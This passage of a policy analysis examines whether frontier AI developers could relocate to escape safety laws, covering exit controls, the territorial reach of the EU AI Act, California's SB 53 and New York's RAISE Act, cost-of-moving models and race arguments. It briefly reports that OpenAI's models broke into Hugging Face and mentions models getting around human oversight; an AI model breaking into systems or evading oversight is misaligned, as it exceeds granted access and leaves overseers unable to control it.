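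China's government could do this because it still had power over those involved. The founders were in China when it restricted their travel, and Meta earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. American law has no routine equivalent of the exit ban, although a court can take away a criminal defendant's passport.

AFP still described Manus as a Singapore company in August, so Beijing had reversed the sale but not the move. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told AFP that Beijing had "tolerated" companies moving to Singapore for a while and that the Manus case marked a turning point. The government let 40 engineers leave but intervened when a large American technology company bought their company. This fits Redwood's view that governments react most strongly to a visible loss of control, and it suggests that a quieter departure might succeed.

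### Would Washington really use its powers?

Readers of Redwood's essay questioned whether the US government would put national security ahead of business, since it had let Nvidia sell some of its chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to get licences to export certain chips there.

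Redwood replies that selling chips abroad affects American interests differently from losing a company. When Nvidia exports chips, its profits and jobs stay in the United States, and officials can argue that the sales make other countries dependent on American technology. Officials can also stop later sales. If a frontier developer left, the country would lose some of the developer's profits and might not be able to bring the company back.

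The November chip rule supports this reply, because it shows the same administration would tighten controls despite the cost to the industry. Some businesses might also favour a block. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, and they could lose a major customer if it moved to a foreign cloud company. Still, the government loosened and tightened its chip policy within a year, so its response to a departure several years from now is hard to predict.

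Another objection is that a company could leave gradually. Foreign AI companies such as France's Mistral already hire people from American laboratories and buy American chips, and the US government hasn't tried to stop them. Redwood agrees that staff can leave but says they can't take the weights, the money or enough chips with them. It also expects the government to react much more strongly to a mass departure than to a few people leaving at a time, and expects a substantial backlash if a whole company moved, even gradually.

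That last prediction is the weakest part of Redwood's argument. American developers are already expanding in London, Dublin and Zurich without any such backlash, and the Trump administration supported the campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans to run a gigawatt of chips. Redwood cites the AI Diffusion Rule as a sign of political will. That rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration has repealed it.

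A company that expanded abroad for five years would have much less to lose if the US government then blocked its exports. The government might still have power over it, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, including many data centres abroad, and the government could order them to stop serving the company. To avoid this, the company would need to house its chips in foreign-owned data centres and buy them from a supplier that could defy American export controls. No such supplier can yet match Nvidia.

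The company would also need a host country that could resist American pressure. Redwood expects the US government to block moves to allied countries too, and notes that the US has threatened allies before to make them enforce its chip controls against China. Canada has the electricity and the researchers, but it depends heavily on trade with the United States.

### When a government can't or won't block the exit

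The government does not have to use any of these powers. A president who disliked a safety law could let a company leave because of it, or threaten to do so to press Congress for a weaker law. But the Trump administration also wants the United States to lead the world in AI, and it has tried to override state AI laws, which would remove a company's reason to leave. An administration like that would probably try to weaken or override a safety law before it let a company leave because of it.

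Powers to stop companies from leaving are therefore most useful to a government that intends to enforce its own safety rules. They would also matter most under strict rules, such as a limit on training compute, because companies have little reason to leave over lighter ones, such as a disclosure law.

Smaller countries have much weaker powers. Britain can block a foreign takeover of an AI company on national security grounds, and EU countries can require licences for some sensitive exports. But neither can cut a company off from Nvidia's chips or the dollar banking system. EU law also gives companies the right to set up in other member states, so Austria could do little to stop an Austrian developer from moving to Germany.

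A small country may have to pay a company to stay. In March 2024, after ASML had signalled that it might expand outside the Netherlands, the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion in spending on housing, transport, education and the electricity grid in the Eindhoven region, where the company has its headquarters. ASML later planned a large new campus there.

American states can offer money too, but they have no power to block an exit. California can't stop a developer from moving to Texas.

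## Does leaving put a developer beyond the rules?

California's safety law may still apply to a developer that moves to Texas, so the state may not need to stop the move. Whether the law applies depends on its territorial reach, meaning the connection to California that makes a company subject to it.

A law can apply to companies that are incorporated in a place, train models there, have offices and staff there, or sell there. If the law depends on sales, a developer can escape it only by giving up its customers there, so moving doesn't help. Such a law sets a market-access condition, which means a product must meet certain requirements to be sold in a place, wherever the company made it. The FDA applies this kind of condition to drugs that companies test abroad.

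### Which links the laws use

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on where a developer sells. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems (products built around a model).

Because its rules apply to models sold in the EU, the EU can regulate some of what happens during training abroad. European authors and publishers can opt out of having their work copied for data extraction. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, an introductory paragraph explaining the Act's purpose, developers should have a policy that respects these opt-outs wherever the copying took place. A developer that trained in Abu Dhabi on French novels whose publishers had opted out could therefore have trouble selling its model in Paris.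 MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage. The recital may not fully achieve this, because copyright law normally covers only copying within a country, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, without limiting where the training happens or where the developer sells. Read literally, the law would cover a laboratory in Seoul that had never had a Californian customer. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California's courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct entirely outside the state unless lawmakers clearly intended them to. In practice, the law should cover developers that work in California or offer their models there.

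New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, is more explicit and covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to someone else, so having customers in New York is enough to bring a model under the law. A large developer may not do any of these things in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This is a mild condition on market access, because the developer has to file information but doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

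### From San Francisco to Austin to Abu Dhabi

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is large enough to be covered by all three laws and sells its models in Europe, California and New York. It moves its legal seat, staff and all its training to Austin, Texas, and a few years later moves everything again to Abu Dhabi. The table shows which duties would still apply.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
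|---|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | Applies, through sales | Applies, through work and sales | Applies, through sales |
| In Austin | No change | Applies through sales, but less certainly to models used only in Texas | No change |
| In Abu Dhabi | No change | As in Austin, but penalties are harder to collect | Same duties, but penalties are harder to collect |
| In Abu Dhabi, with no sales in the three places | Most duties end | No exemption in the text, but very hard to enforce | Duties end |

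The move to Austin would gain the developer very little, because it would still have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to California. The main change would probably be for its researchers in Austin, who might lose SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers. Those protections are part of California's Labor Code, which generally covers people who work in California.

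Moving to Abu Dhabi would make the developer's offices and bank accounts harder for American courts to reach, but its duties would hardly change as long as it kept its customers. The move could also require American export licences. Only the last step, giving up three markets, would free the developer from most of the rules.

### What a market is worth

The cost of that last step depends on where a developer's customers are. Revenue at older technology companies is a rough guide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Meta told investors that 16% of its revenue that year came from advertising in the EU and a few neighbouring countries.

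A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue and the same pattern of sales would lose about $6.4 billion a year by leaving the EU (16% of revenue) and $19.6 billion by leaving the United States (49%). California produces roughly 14% of America's economic output, so leaving that state alone might cost 14% of $19.6 billion, or $2.7 billion.

The largest European fine for this developer would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is less than a fifth of what it would lose each year by leaving. The Commission's power to restrict sales is therefore a more serious threat than its power to fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines.

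The estimate is rough because Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while AI developers sell subscriptions and computing services. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit. A developer short of chips could use the ones that had served Europeans to serve customers elsewhere. But a bank with offices in New York and Paris might prefer one AI supplier for both, so a developer that left Europe could also lose some American business.

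### Do European rules spread to the rest of the world?

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide without any treaty. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers around the world after the EU required them. Bradford argued that this happens under five conditions.

- The market is too valuable for companies to give up.
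- The regulator has the skills and powers to enforce its rules.
- The government wants stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

The EU has a large market, relatively strict rules and consumers who won't relocate, but its capacity to enforce the AI Act is more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new enforcement powers took effect.

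The condition about separate versions is harder to judge, because it depends on the duty. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, since a copy in Texas is the same file. A test for dangerous capabilities also gives the same information wherever people use the model. But a developer can easily switch off a feature for European users or release a model three months later in Europe.

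Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to have a Brussels effect, especially on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, from large American technology companies. They also considered how early in production a company would need to split its product. A company that wants a different version for Americans has to train two models if a European rule changes the training data, but if the rule only requires a label in the chat window, the company can add the label for Europeans alone.

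Their main prediction can't yet be tested, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. For frontier models, the evidence is mixed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most leading developers evidently wanted to keep their European customers. But companies had also withheld products from Europe, which is a cheap way to treat Europe as a separate market and weakens the effect.

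It is also hard to credit the EU with what developers do elsewhere. The major companies publish safety frameworks that apply to their models worldwide, but California's lawmakers found in SB 53 that these developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily. American states have copied each other more than they have copied Europe. New York's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, and neither state adopted Europe's broader scope.

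### A game between governments and companies

In 2025, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold described AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either accepts this or extends its law, for example to foreign conduct that has effects at home. A company that doesn't want to comply with the extended law can still leave the market.

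This produces four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are cases from recent AI policy.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | The harm seems small, enforcement costs too much, or companies have captured the regulator | Frontier safety in most American states |
| Compliance | Evasion costs more than compliance, or companies fear stricter rules later | Developers' published frameworks under SB 53 |
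| Partial evasion | The government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes | Chinese training in Malaysia before November 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Compliance costs more than the market is worth | Meta's multimodal Llama models in the EU |

A hypothetical example shows how a company might choose between complying, evading the rules and leaving. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year, and evasion costs $10 million in legal and technical work. If the government has a 5% chance of closing the loophole and collecting $200 million in penalties, the expected penalty is $10 million. Evasion then costs $20 million in total, which is less than complying. If the chance rises to 20%, evasion costs $50 million and the company complies. But if the company earns only $25 million a year in that market before either cost, both options lose money at the 20% chance, and it would do better to leave.

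The American chip controls followed these steps closely, from the first export limits to the November 2026 rule on rented computing. A developer that finds a gap in a safety law should therefore expect the government to close it if it cares enough.

When several countries regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. Countries can tolerate their differences, agree on common rules, follow one powerful regulator, or insist on rules so different that companies need separate products. They consider a Brussels effect unlikely in the next few years, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy. They expect countries to act independently on matters such as computing infrastructure and to cooperate where they clearly benefit. The game helps identify what each side cares about, but it doesn't measure the size of the costs, so it can't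 predict which outcome a particular law will produce.

### Models that never go on sale

A law based on sales can miss a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 inside the company for six months before releasing it. A developer could also keep its best model to itself permanently and use it to design the next one.

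California and New York both require developers to report on their internal use of models. Both states also require large developers to manage the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In New York, however, this covers only models with a link to the state.

The European position is less clear. Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and models used only for scientific research. A developer could argue that one of these exclusions covers a model that helps its engineers build other models.

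But there are good arguments that the Act does cover internal use. It applies to companies that put an AI system into service for their own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system that is in service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. Pistillo concludes that the Act probably covers internal use unless the developer made the model solely for scientific research and uses it only for that.

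Even if he is right, this helps mainly with models that people use inside the EU. If researchers in Abu Dhabi used a model there and nobody in Europe used its output, the Act would hardly apply. But under the Code of Practice, a developer that plans to sell the model in Europe should assess its risks throughout the model's life, including before release.

A developer could exploit this gap by training a very large model in Abu Dhabi, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller model to sell in New York. If the smaller model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the RAISE Act would cover neither, because the large model would have no link to New York and the small one wouldn't count as a frontier model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of the bill covered such "distilled" models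 but the final one does not.

Regulators may also fail to notice problems inside a company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement).

### Published weights and unpaid fines

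Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. California's and New York's laws treat this as deployment, because their definitions include making a model available for copying. The EU exempts many open models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk. Rules are harder to enforce after the weights are published, because a government can order a company to switch off a chatbot but can't recall a file from thousands of private computers.

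A developer in Abu Dhabi could also publish a model's weights under a licence that excludes Europeans, as Meta did with some Llama models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that built the model into a product for the European market would then have to meet the legal obligations for the model. That company might be a small software firm that had no part in training the model and couldn't properly assess its risks.

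A foreign company can also refuse to pay a fine. France fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 for breaking privacy law, then another €5.2 million for ignoring the first order. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. The EU AI Act tries to reduce this problem by requiring many foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Mondaq's *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act* calls this role crucial. It gives the regulator someone to contact, though the representative may not have enough money to pay a fine.

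When a company has no local assets, blocking its sales can work better than fining it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. Some people could still reach the service on the web. But a frontier developer earns much of its money from businesses, and a large European bank is unlikely to build its software on a service its government has banned.

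A home government might also retaliate. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in Europe's rules for online content. Neither dispute concerned AI safety, but the Commission would have to expect a similar reaction if it blocked an American frontier model. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi would lose some of this protection, because the Emirates have much less power over European trade.

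### What can California demand of a company in Texas?

American states don't face tariffs from each other, but the Constitution limits what they can regulate. It gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

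The Supreme Court's main recent decision on the subject is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces. Californians get almost all their pork from other states, so farmers in places such as Iowa would bear most of the cost. The farmers argued that California was in effect regulating farms outside its borders.

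All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it has large effects elsewhere. The court let California's law stand, although four justices thought the farmers should have had another chance to prove that it burdened trade too heavily. The court distinguished California's law from an Illinois takeover law that could apply to deals with no connection to Illinois.

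This makes it fairly safe, legally, for a state to set conditions on access to its market. California can probably require a developer in Austin to test a model before offering it to Californians, as long as the state holds Californian developers to the same rule. California would have much more trouble regulating a model that the developer used only in Texas. SB 53 contains no territorial limit, so a developer that had moved might challenge its duties on internal use first. MultiState suggests that the RAISE Act's explicit link to New York could help it survive such a challenge.

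A state also needs to collect its penalties. Texas courts generally have to enforce money judgments from California, but they may not have to enforce a penalty that a company owes to the state itself. California could still try to collect from the developer's Californian customers or seize any property the developer had left in the state. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 itself gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

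### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could close some of these gaps by covering everything a developer does once the developer is subject to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a law that applies to companies rather than to particular models. Their example would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

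Such a law could require the company to report on training, internal use, security and secret algorithms for all its models. If selling a small model in New York brought the developer in Abu Dhabi under the law, the developer would also have to report on the large model it kept to itself. Capital rules that also cover a bank's foreign loans work the same way.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring this approach, rather than relocation, is their argument that training compute has become a poor measure of danger. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute was probably well below California's threshold. Models can also be more dangerous in combination than alone. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

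A company might try to avoid the spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. SB 53 is already partly the kind of law they propose, because many of its duties concern the developer's organisation, although a model's training compute is what brings a developer under it.

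They accept that their proposal would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the frontier. Their sample definition of a covered company also mentions no place, so it doesn't settle where the rules would apply. A state that used a sale in New York to regulate a laboratory in Abu Dhabi would go further than the Supreme Court clearly allowed in the pork case. The EU or Congress would have more freedom to do so.

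Either would still need a way to check what happened in the laboratory. They could allow the developer to sell only if it lets inspectors in, much as the FDA can disregard foreign trial data that it can't verify. The developer could refuse, but it would lose access to the market.

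## How costly must a safety rule be before moving pays?

A developer gains from moving only if the rule it escapes would have cost it more than the move does:

R × T > M + B + L

- *R* is the yearly cost that the move would avoid. If a law applies through sales, *R* is zero unless the developer also gives up those customers.
- *T* is the number of years the rule would otherwise apply. The developer has to guess this, because lawmakers may tighten or repeal the rule, or the new host country may copy it.
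- *M* is the cost of the move, including lost time, abandoned buildings and researchers who refuse to go.
- *B* is the expected loss from a blocked exit, meaning the chance that the government stops the move multiplied by what the developer would then lose.
- *L* is the profit the developer gives up, over the same years, in markets it can no longer serve.

If the rule's cost varies from year to year, the total is the sum of the yearly costs, not one year's cost multiplied by *T*. Later costs should also be discounted. At the Carnegie model's rate of 6% a year, a cost of $1 a year forever is worth $1 ÷ 0.06, or about $16.67, today.

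### What compliance costs

No one seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The nearest estimate is for New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost at most $562,000.

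Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no obvious reason to prefer a low figure. He also based his estimate on the June 2025 text, which required regular outside audits. The final act makes those audits optional and, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), has lower penalties. But in AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, he calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and his own figures vary widely, which supports that claim.

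The most detailed figures for Europe are in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, not the later Code of Practice. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated about €644,000 for extra internal evaluations, €410,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion needed to build the model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the share was 1.34%.

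These shares are small partly because the calculation includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of that. The staffing assumption of five extra people for a little over five months also looks modest.

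The final Code may cost more or less than the draft, but it seems to add expense more than delay. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that developers don't have to give regulators their full reports until they release a model. They consider this dangerous and want interim reports before release.

The price of an independent audit depends on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Future Society's €410,000 would probably buy an audit near the bottom of that range. Auditors who worked inside a company all year would cost far more, for example $10 million for twenty auditors at $500,000 each.

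California's vetoed SB 1047 doesn't seem to have a published compliance estimate either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill's fines went up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $1 billion of compute, the maximum fine would have been $100 million and then $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Under one version of SB 1047, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, developers had to assess a model's risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. They might have had to wait for the auditor, so that version could have caused delays as well as expense.

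Training budgets are much larger than any of these compliance estimates. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if past trends continued. The table compares a run of that size with the estimates and with the cost assumed for a disclosure law in the first case below. The assumed cost is deliberately high, enough to pay 40 specialists $500,000 each.

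| Rule | Source of the figure | Cost | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill, June 2025 | Rinehart, using AI models; $200 an hour assumed | up to $562,000 in the first year | 0.06% |
| European Parliament's draft, 2023 | The Future Society | about €1.4 million per model | under 0.2% |
| Hypothetical disclosure law | assumption | $20 million a year | 2% |

Compliance can become much more expensive as rules accumulate. O'Keefe and Frazier quote an estimate from about 2015 that HSBC was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, a quarter of its American business's operating budget. But AI may make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future models to run safety tests, compile reports and notify regulators of incidents, though not to guard a data centre. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once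 AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

### Four cases

The following cases all involve a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue. In the first three, the developer loses a year's use of a one-gigawatt cluster by moving. The Carnegie model values a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100 MW data centre, so the move costs $5.5 billion if the cost grows in proportion to size, an assumption that doesn't come from the Carnegie paper. The calculations initially leave out blocked exits and lost markets, which makes moving look more attractive than it is.

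Suppose a disclosure law costs a developer $20 million a year and moving would avoid all of it. The developer would need 275 years to recover the $5.5 billion cost of moving. If future savings are discounted at 6%, it would never recover that cost, because saving $20 million a year forever is worth only $333 million today. At that rate, a permanent rule would have to cost at least $330 million a year before moving paid. HSBC spent more than that on complying with financial crime rules, but the estimates for AI rules are far lower.

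**A three-month hold on releases.** Suppose a law delays one release a year by three months, and the new model would bring in 10% of the developer's revenue, or $5 billion a year. If the company loses three months of that revenue for good, the hold costs it $1.25 billion a year. By avoiding the hold, it would recover the $5.5 billion cost of moving in 4.4 years.

A company that expected the hold to last ten years might therefore consider moving, but only if the law depended on where the company worked. If the law covered every model sold in the United States, the company would have to give up its American customers to avoid it. If its sales were split across countries like Alphabet's, it would lose 49% of its revenue, or $24.5 billion a year, to avoid a hold that cost about $0.6 billion a year in the American market.

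**A limit on training.** Suppose investors value the company at $500 billion, and a ceiling on training compute would reduce that to $200 billion. Escaping the ceiling would be worth $300 billion, about 55 times the assumed $5.5 billion cost of moving. If a failed attempt cost only that $5.5 billion, trying would pay unless the government was more than 98% likely to stop it. The government could make failure much more expensive by freezing the company's assets or prosecuting its managers.

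Losing markets could also make the move unprofitable. Assume the company's value falls in proportion to its lost sales. If the company left and the United States shut it out, it would keep 51% of its original value, or $255 billion, still more than the $200 billion it would be worth if it stayed. If the EU shut it out too, it would lose another 16% of its original value and be worth $175 billion, so it would do better to stay and accept the limit.

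**The next cluster abroad.** The company could leave its existing chips where they are and build its next one-gigawatt cluster in a country where it can open just as soon. Moving would then cost only the difference in value between the two sites, which may be close to zero. In principle, even a rule that costs little to follow could then change where the company builds.

In practice the two sites would have to be almost identical. Under the Carnegie model, scaled as before, a one-gigawatt cluster is worth about $100 billion. A disclosure law costing $20 million a year would cost $240 million over the model's twelve years, or 0.24% of that value. A three-month difference in opening dates would matter more than seven times as much as the law.

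Building abroad also might not avoid the rule, since SB 53 applies to a San Francisco developer wherever its chips are. But if a rule covered only training inside the United States, a developer could gradually escape it by building new data centers abroad as it grew, without closing a laboratory or moving a server.

### Which assumptions change the answer?

The result for a disclosure law hardly depends on the assumptions. If the law cost ten times as much and the move cost half as much, the developer would still need almost 14 years to recover the cost of moving. The result for a hold on releases depends on the assumptions much more, as the table shows. Each row makes only the described change to the original case, and only the second row discounts the yearly savings.

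| Assumption about the hold or the move | Years until moving pays |
|---|---|
| Original case | 4.4 |
| Future savings discounted at 6% a year | 5.3 |
| Half of the lost revenue would have gone on costs | 8.8 |
| Customers wait, so the revenue arrives three months late | about 76 |
| The hold lasts a year | 1.1 |
| The move costs three months of computing instead of a year | 1.4 |
| The move loses a year of the cluster's revenue for good | about 19 |

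The last row shows an inconsistency in the original case, which treats revenue as lost for good when a regulator delays a model but as mostly postponed when a move delays a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first ran at full capacity, so a one-gigawatt cluster would earn about $24 billion in a year. If rivals took that business permanently, the move would cost far more than $5.5 billion, and the developer would need about 19 years to recover the cost.

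A frontier developer would probably lose some business permanently in both situations, because customers can switch to a competitor's newer model. The 4.4-year figure therefore makes moving look too attractive if the company loses a year of computing. But a careful company would keep its old cluster running while it built the new one, which could cut the lost time to a few months or less. The outcome depends more on how well the company can overlap the two sites than on the exact discount rate.

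The $5.5 billion also excludes some large costs. A company that physically moved an existing cluster would have to replace the $12 billion of buildings, land and utility connections it left behind. It might also lose researchers whose work is worth more than the buildings.

### How often does money decide where a company goes?

Governments often pay companies to locate or expand in a particular place, and how often this changes companies' decisions is a useful check on claims that a rule will drive them away. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives probably change between 2% and 25% of the decisions they reward. The other 75% to 98% of companies would probably have made a similar choice without the money.

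Even that range may be too high, because Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate the effect. Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* explains that he grouped the studies by their likely bias to allow for this. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how much incentives matter to them, since a company that admits it would come anyway may not get paid. A developer that threatens to leave over a safety rule has a similar reason to exaggerate.

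For a company comparing two sites, avoiding a $20 million cost is worth about as much as receiving a $20 million payment. Data centres already receive much larger incentives. In the Carnegie model, typical state tax breaks over twelve years are worth $338 million to a 100 MW data centre, or about $3.4 billion at one gigawatt if they grow in proportion to size. That is 14 times the cost of the hypothetical disclosure law over the same period. If typical incentives leave at least three-quarters of decisions unchanged, a disclosure law should very rarely determine where a developer builds.

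Bartik's review covers typical incentives, so it can't show how a company would respond to a rule that delayed all its products or stopped it from training its next model. But it supports giving little weight to warnings that companies will leave over rules that only cost them money, if those costs are close to current estimates.

Rules that cause delays deserve more caution. Lawmakers could make moving less attractive by applying the delay to every model sold in their market, wherever its developer works, and by giving reviewers a deadline, as the FDA has for new drug trials. A limit on training would need stronger safeguards against relocation, because a company with most of its value at stake could afford almost any moving cost. The government would have to be able to stop the move, or enough large markets would have to refuse models the company trained after leaving.

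## Could the lead pass to foreign rivals although nobody moves?

A safety rule could make a country lose its technical lead even if every developer stayed. If American developers had to wait six months and Chinese ones carried on as before, the best model might soon be Chinese. Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States often warn of this.

### The race argument

In 2024 an open letter from AI entrepreneurs and researchers said that California's SB 1047 would let "places like China take the lead" (Taipei Times, 2024). In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages in its submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan. It meant that state laws would slow only American companies, because states can't enforce them as easily against Chinese ones, and not that companies would move to China. That August, OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom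 that Chinese companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent rules bogged down their American competitors.

The argument is harder to answer when it is about safety rather than business. If the lead passed to developers whose government demanded less of them, the most dangerous models would come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the American rule wouldn't protect anyone from those models.

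The loss might also be hard to reverse, because developers now use their best models to build the next ones. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, explains how a developer with better models could also improve them faster. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though the estimate is quite uncertain.

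### Three assumptions behind the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning makes a country safer despite the risks of rushing.

His evidence on the first comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage. But if rivals are three months behind, a three-month delay lets them catch up, so his evidence also supports part of the argument he is attacking.

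Abiri's evidence on delay comes from regulators that became faster. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which reportedly cut their authorisation time by 40%. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a quick regulator holds companies up less than a slow one, but they don't compare regulated companies with unregulated foreign rivals. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI, but it asked investors about digital assets. He accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

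He is most convincing on the third assumption. Being first doesn't protect a country from its own developers' models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face came from an American laboratory.

### What happened to polluting industries

Economists have studied the same question about pollution rules for decades. If a government makes domestic steelworks install filters, their costs rise, and foreign steelmakers may take customers from them without anyone moving a factory.

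Most studies found little of this, and Ederington, Levinson and Minier tried to explain why in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). They found that for most American industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs and had no visible effect on trade. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tended to be the hardest to move. Environmental rules had a stronger effect on trade with developing countries, but most trade is between rich countries.

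Climate policy researchers measure displacement as carbon leakage, the share of one country's emission cuts that reappears as extra emissions abroad. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 studies and found average leakage of about 14%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. If the country also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6%.

Most of those figures come from simulations, and studies of what companies did often find smaller effects. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had made them shift emissions out of Europe. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without such targets.

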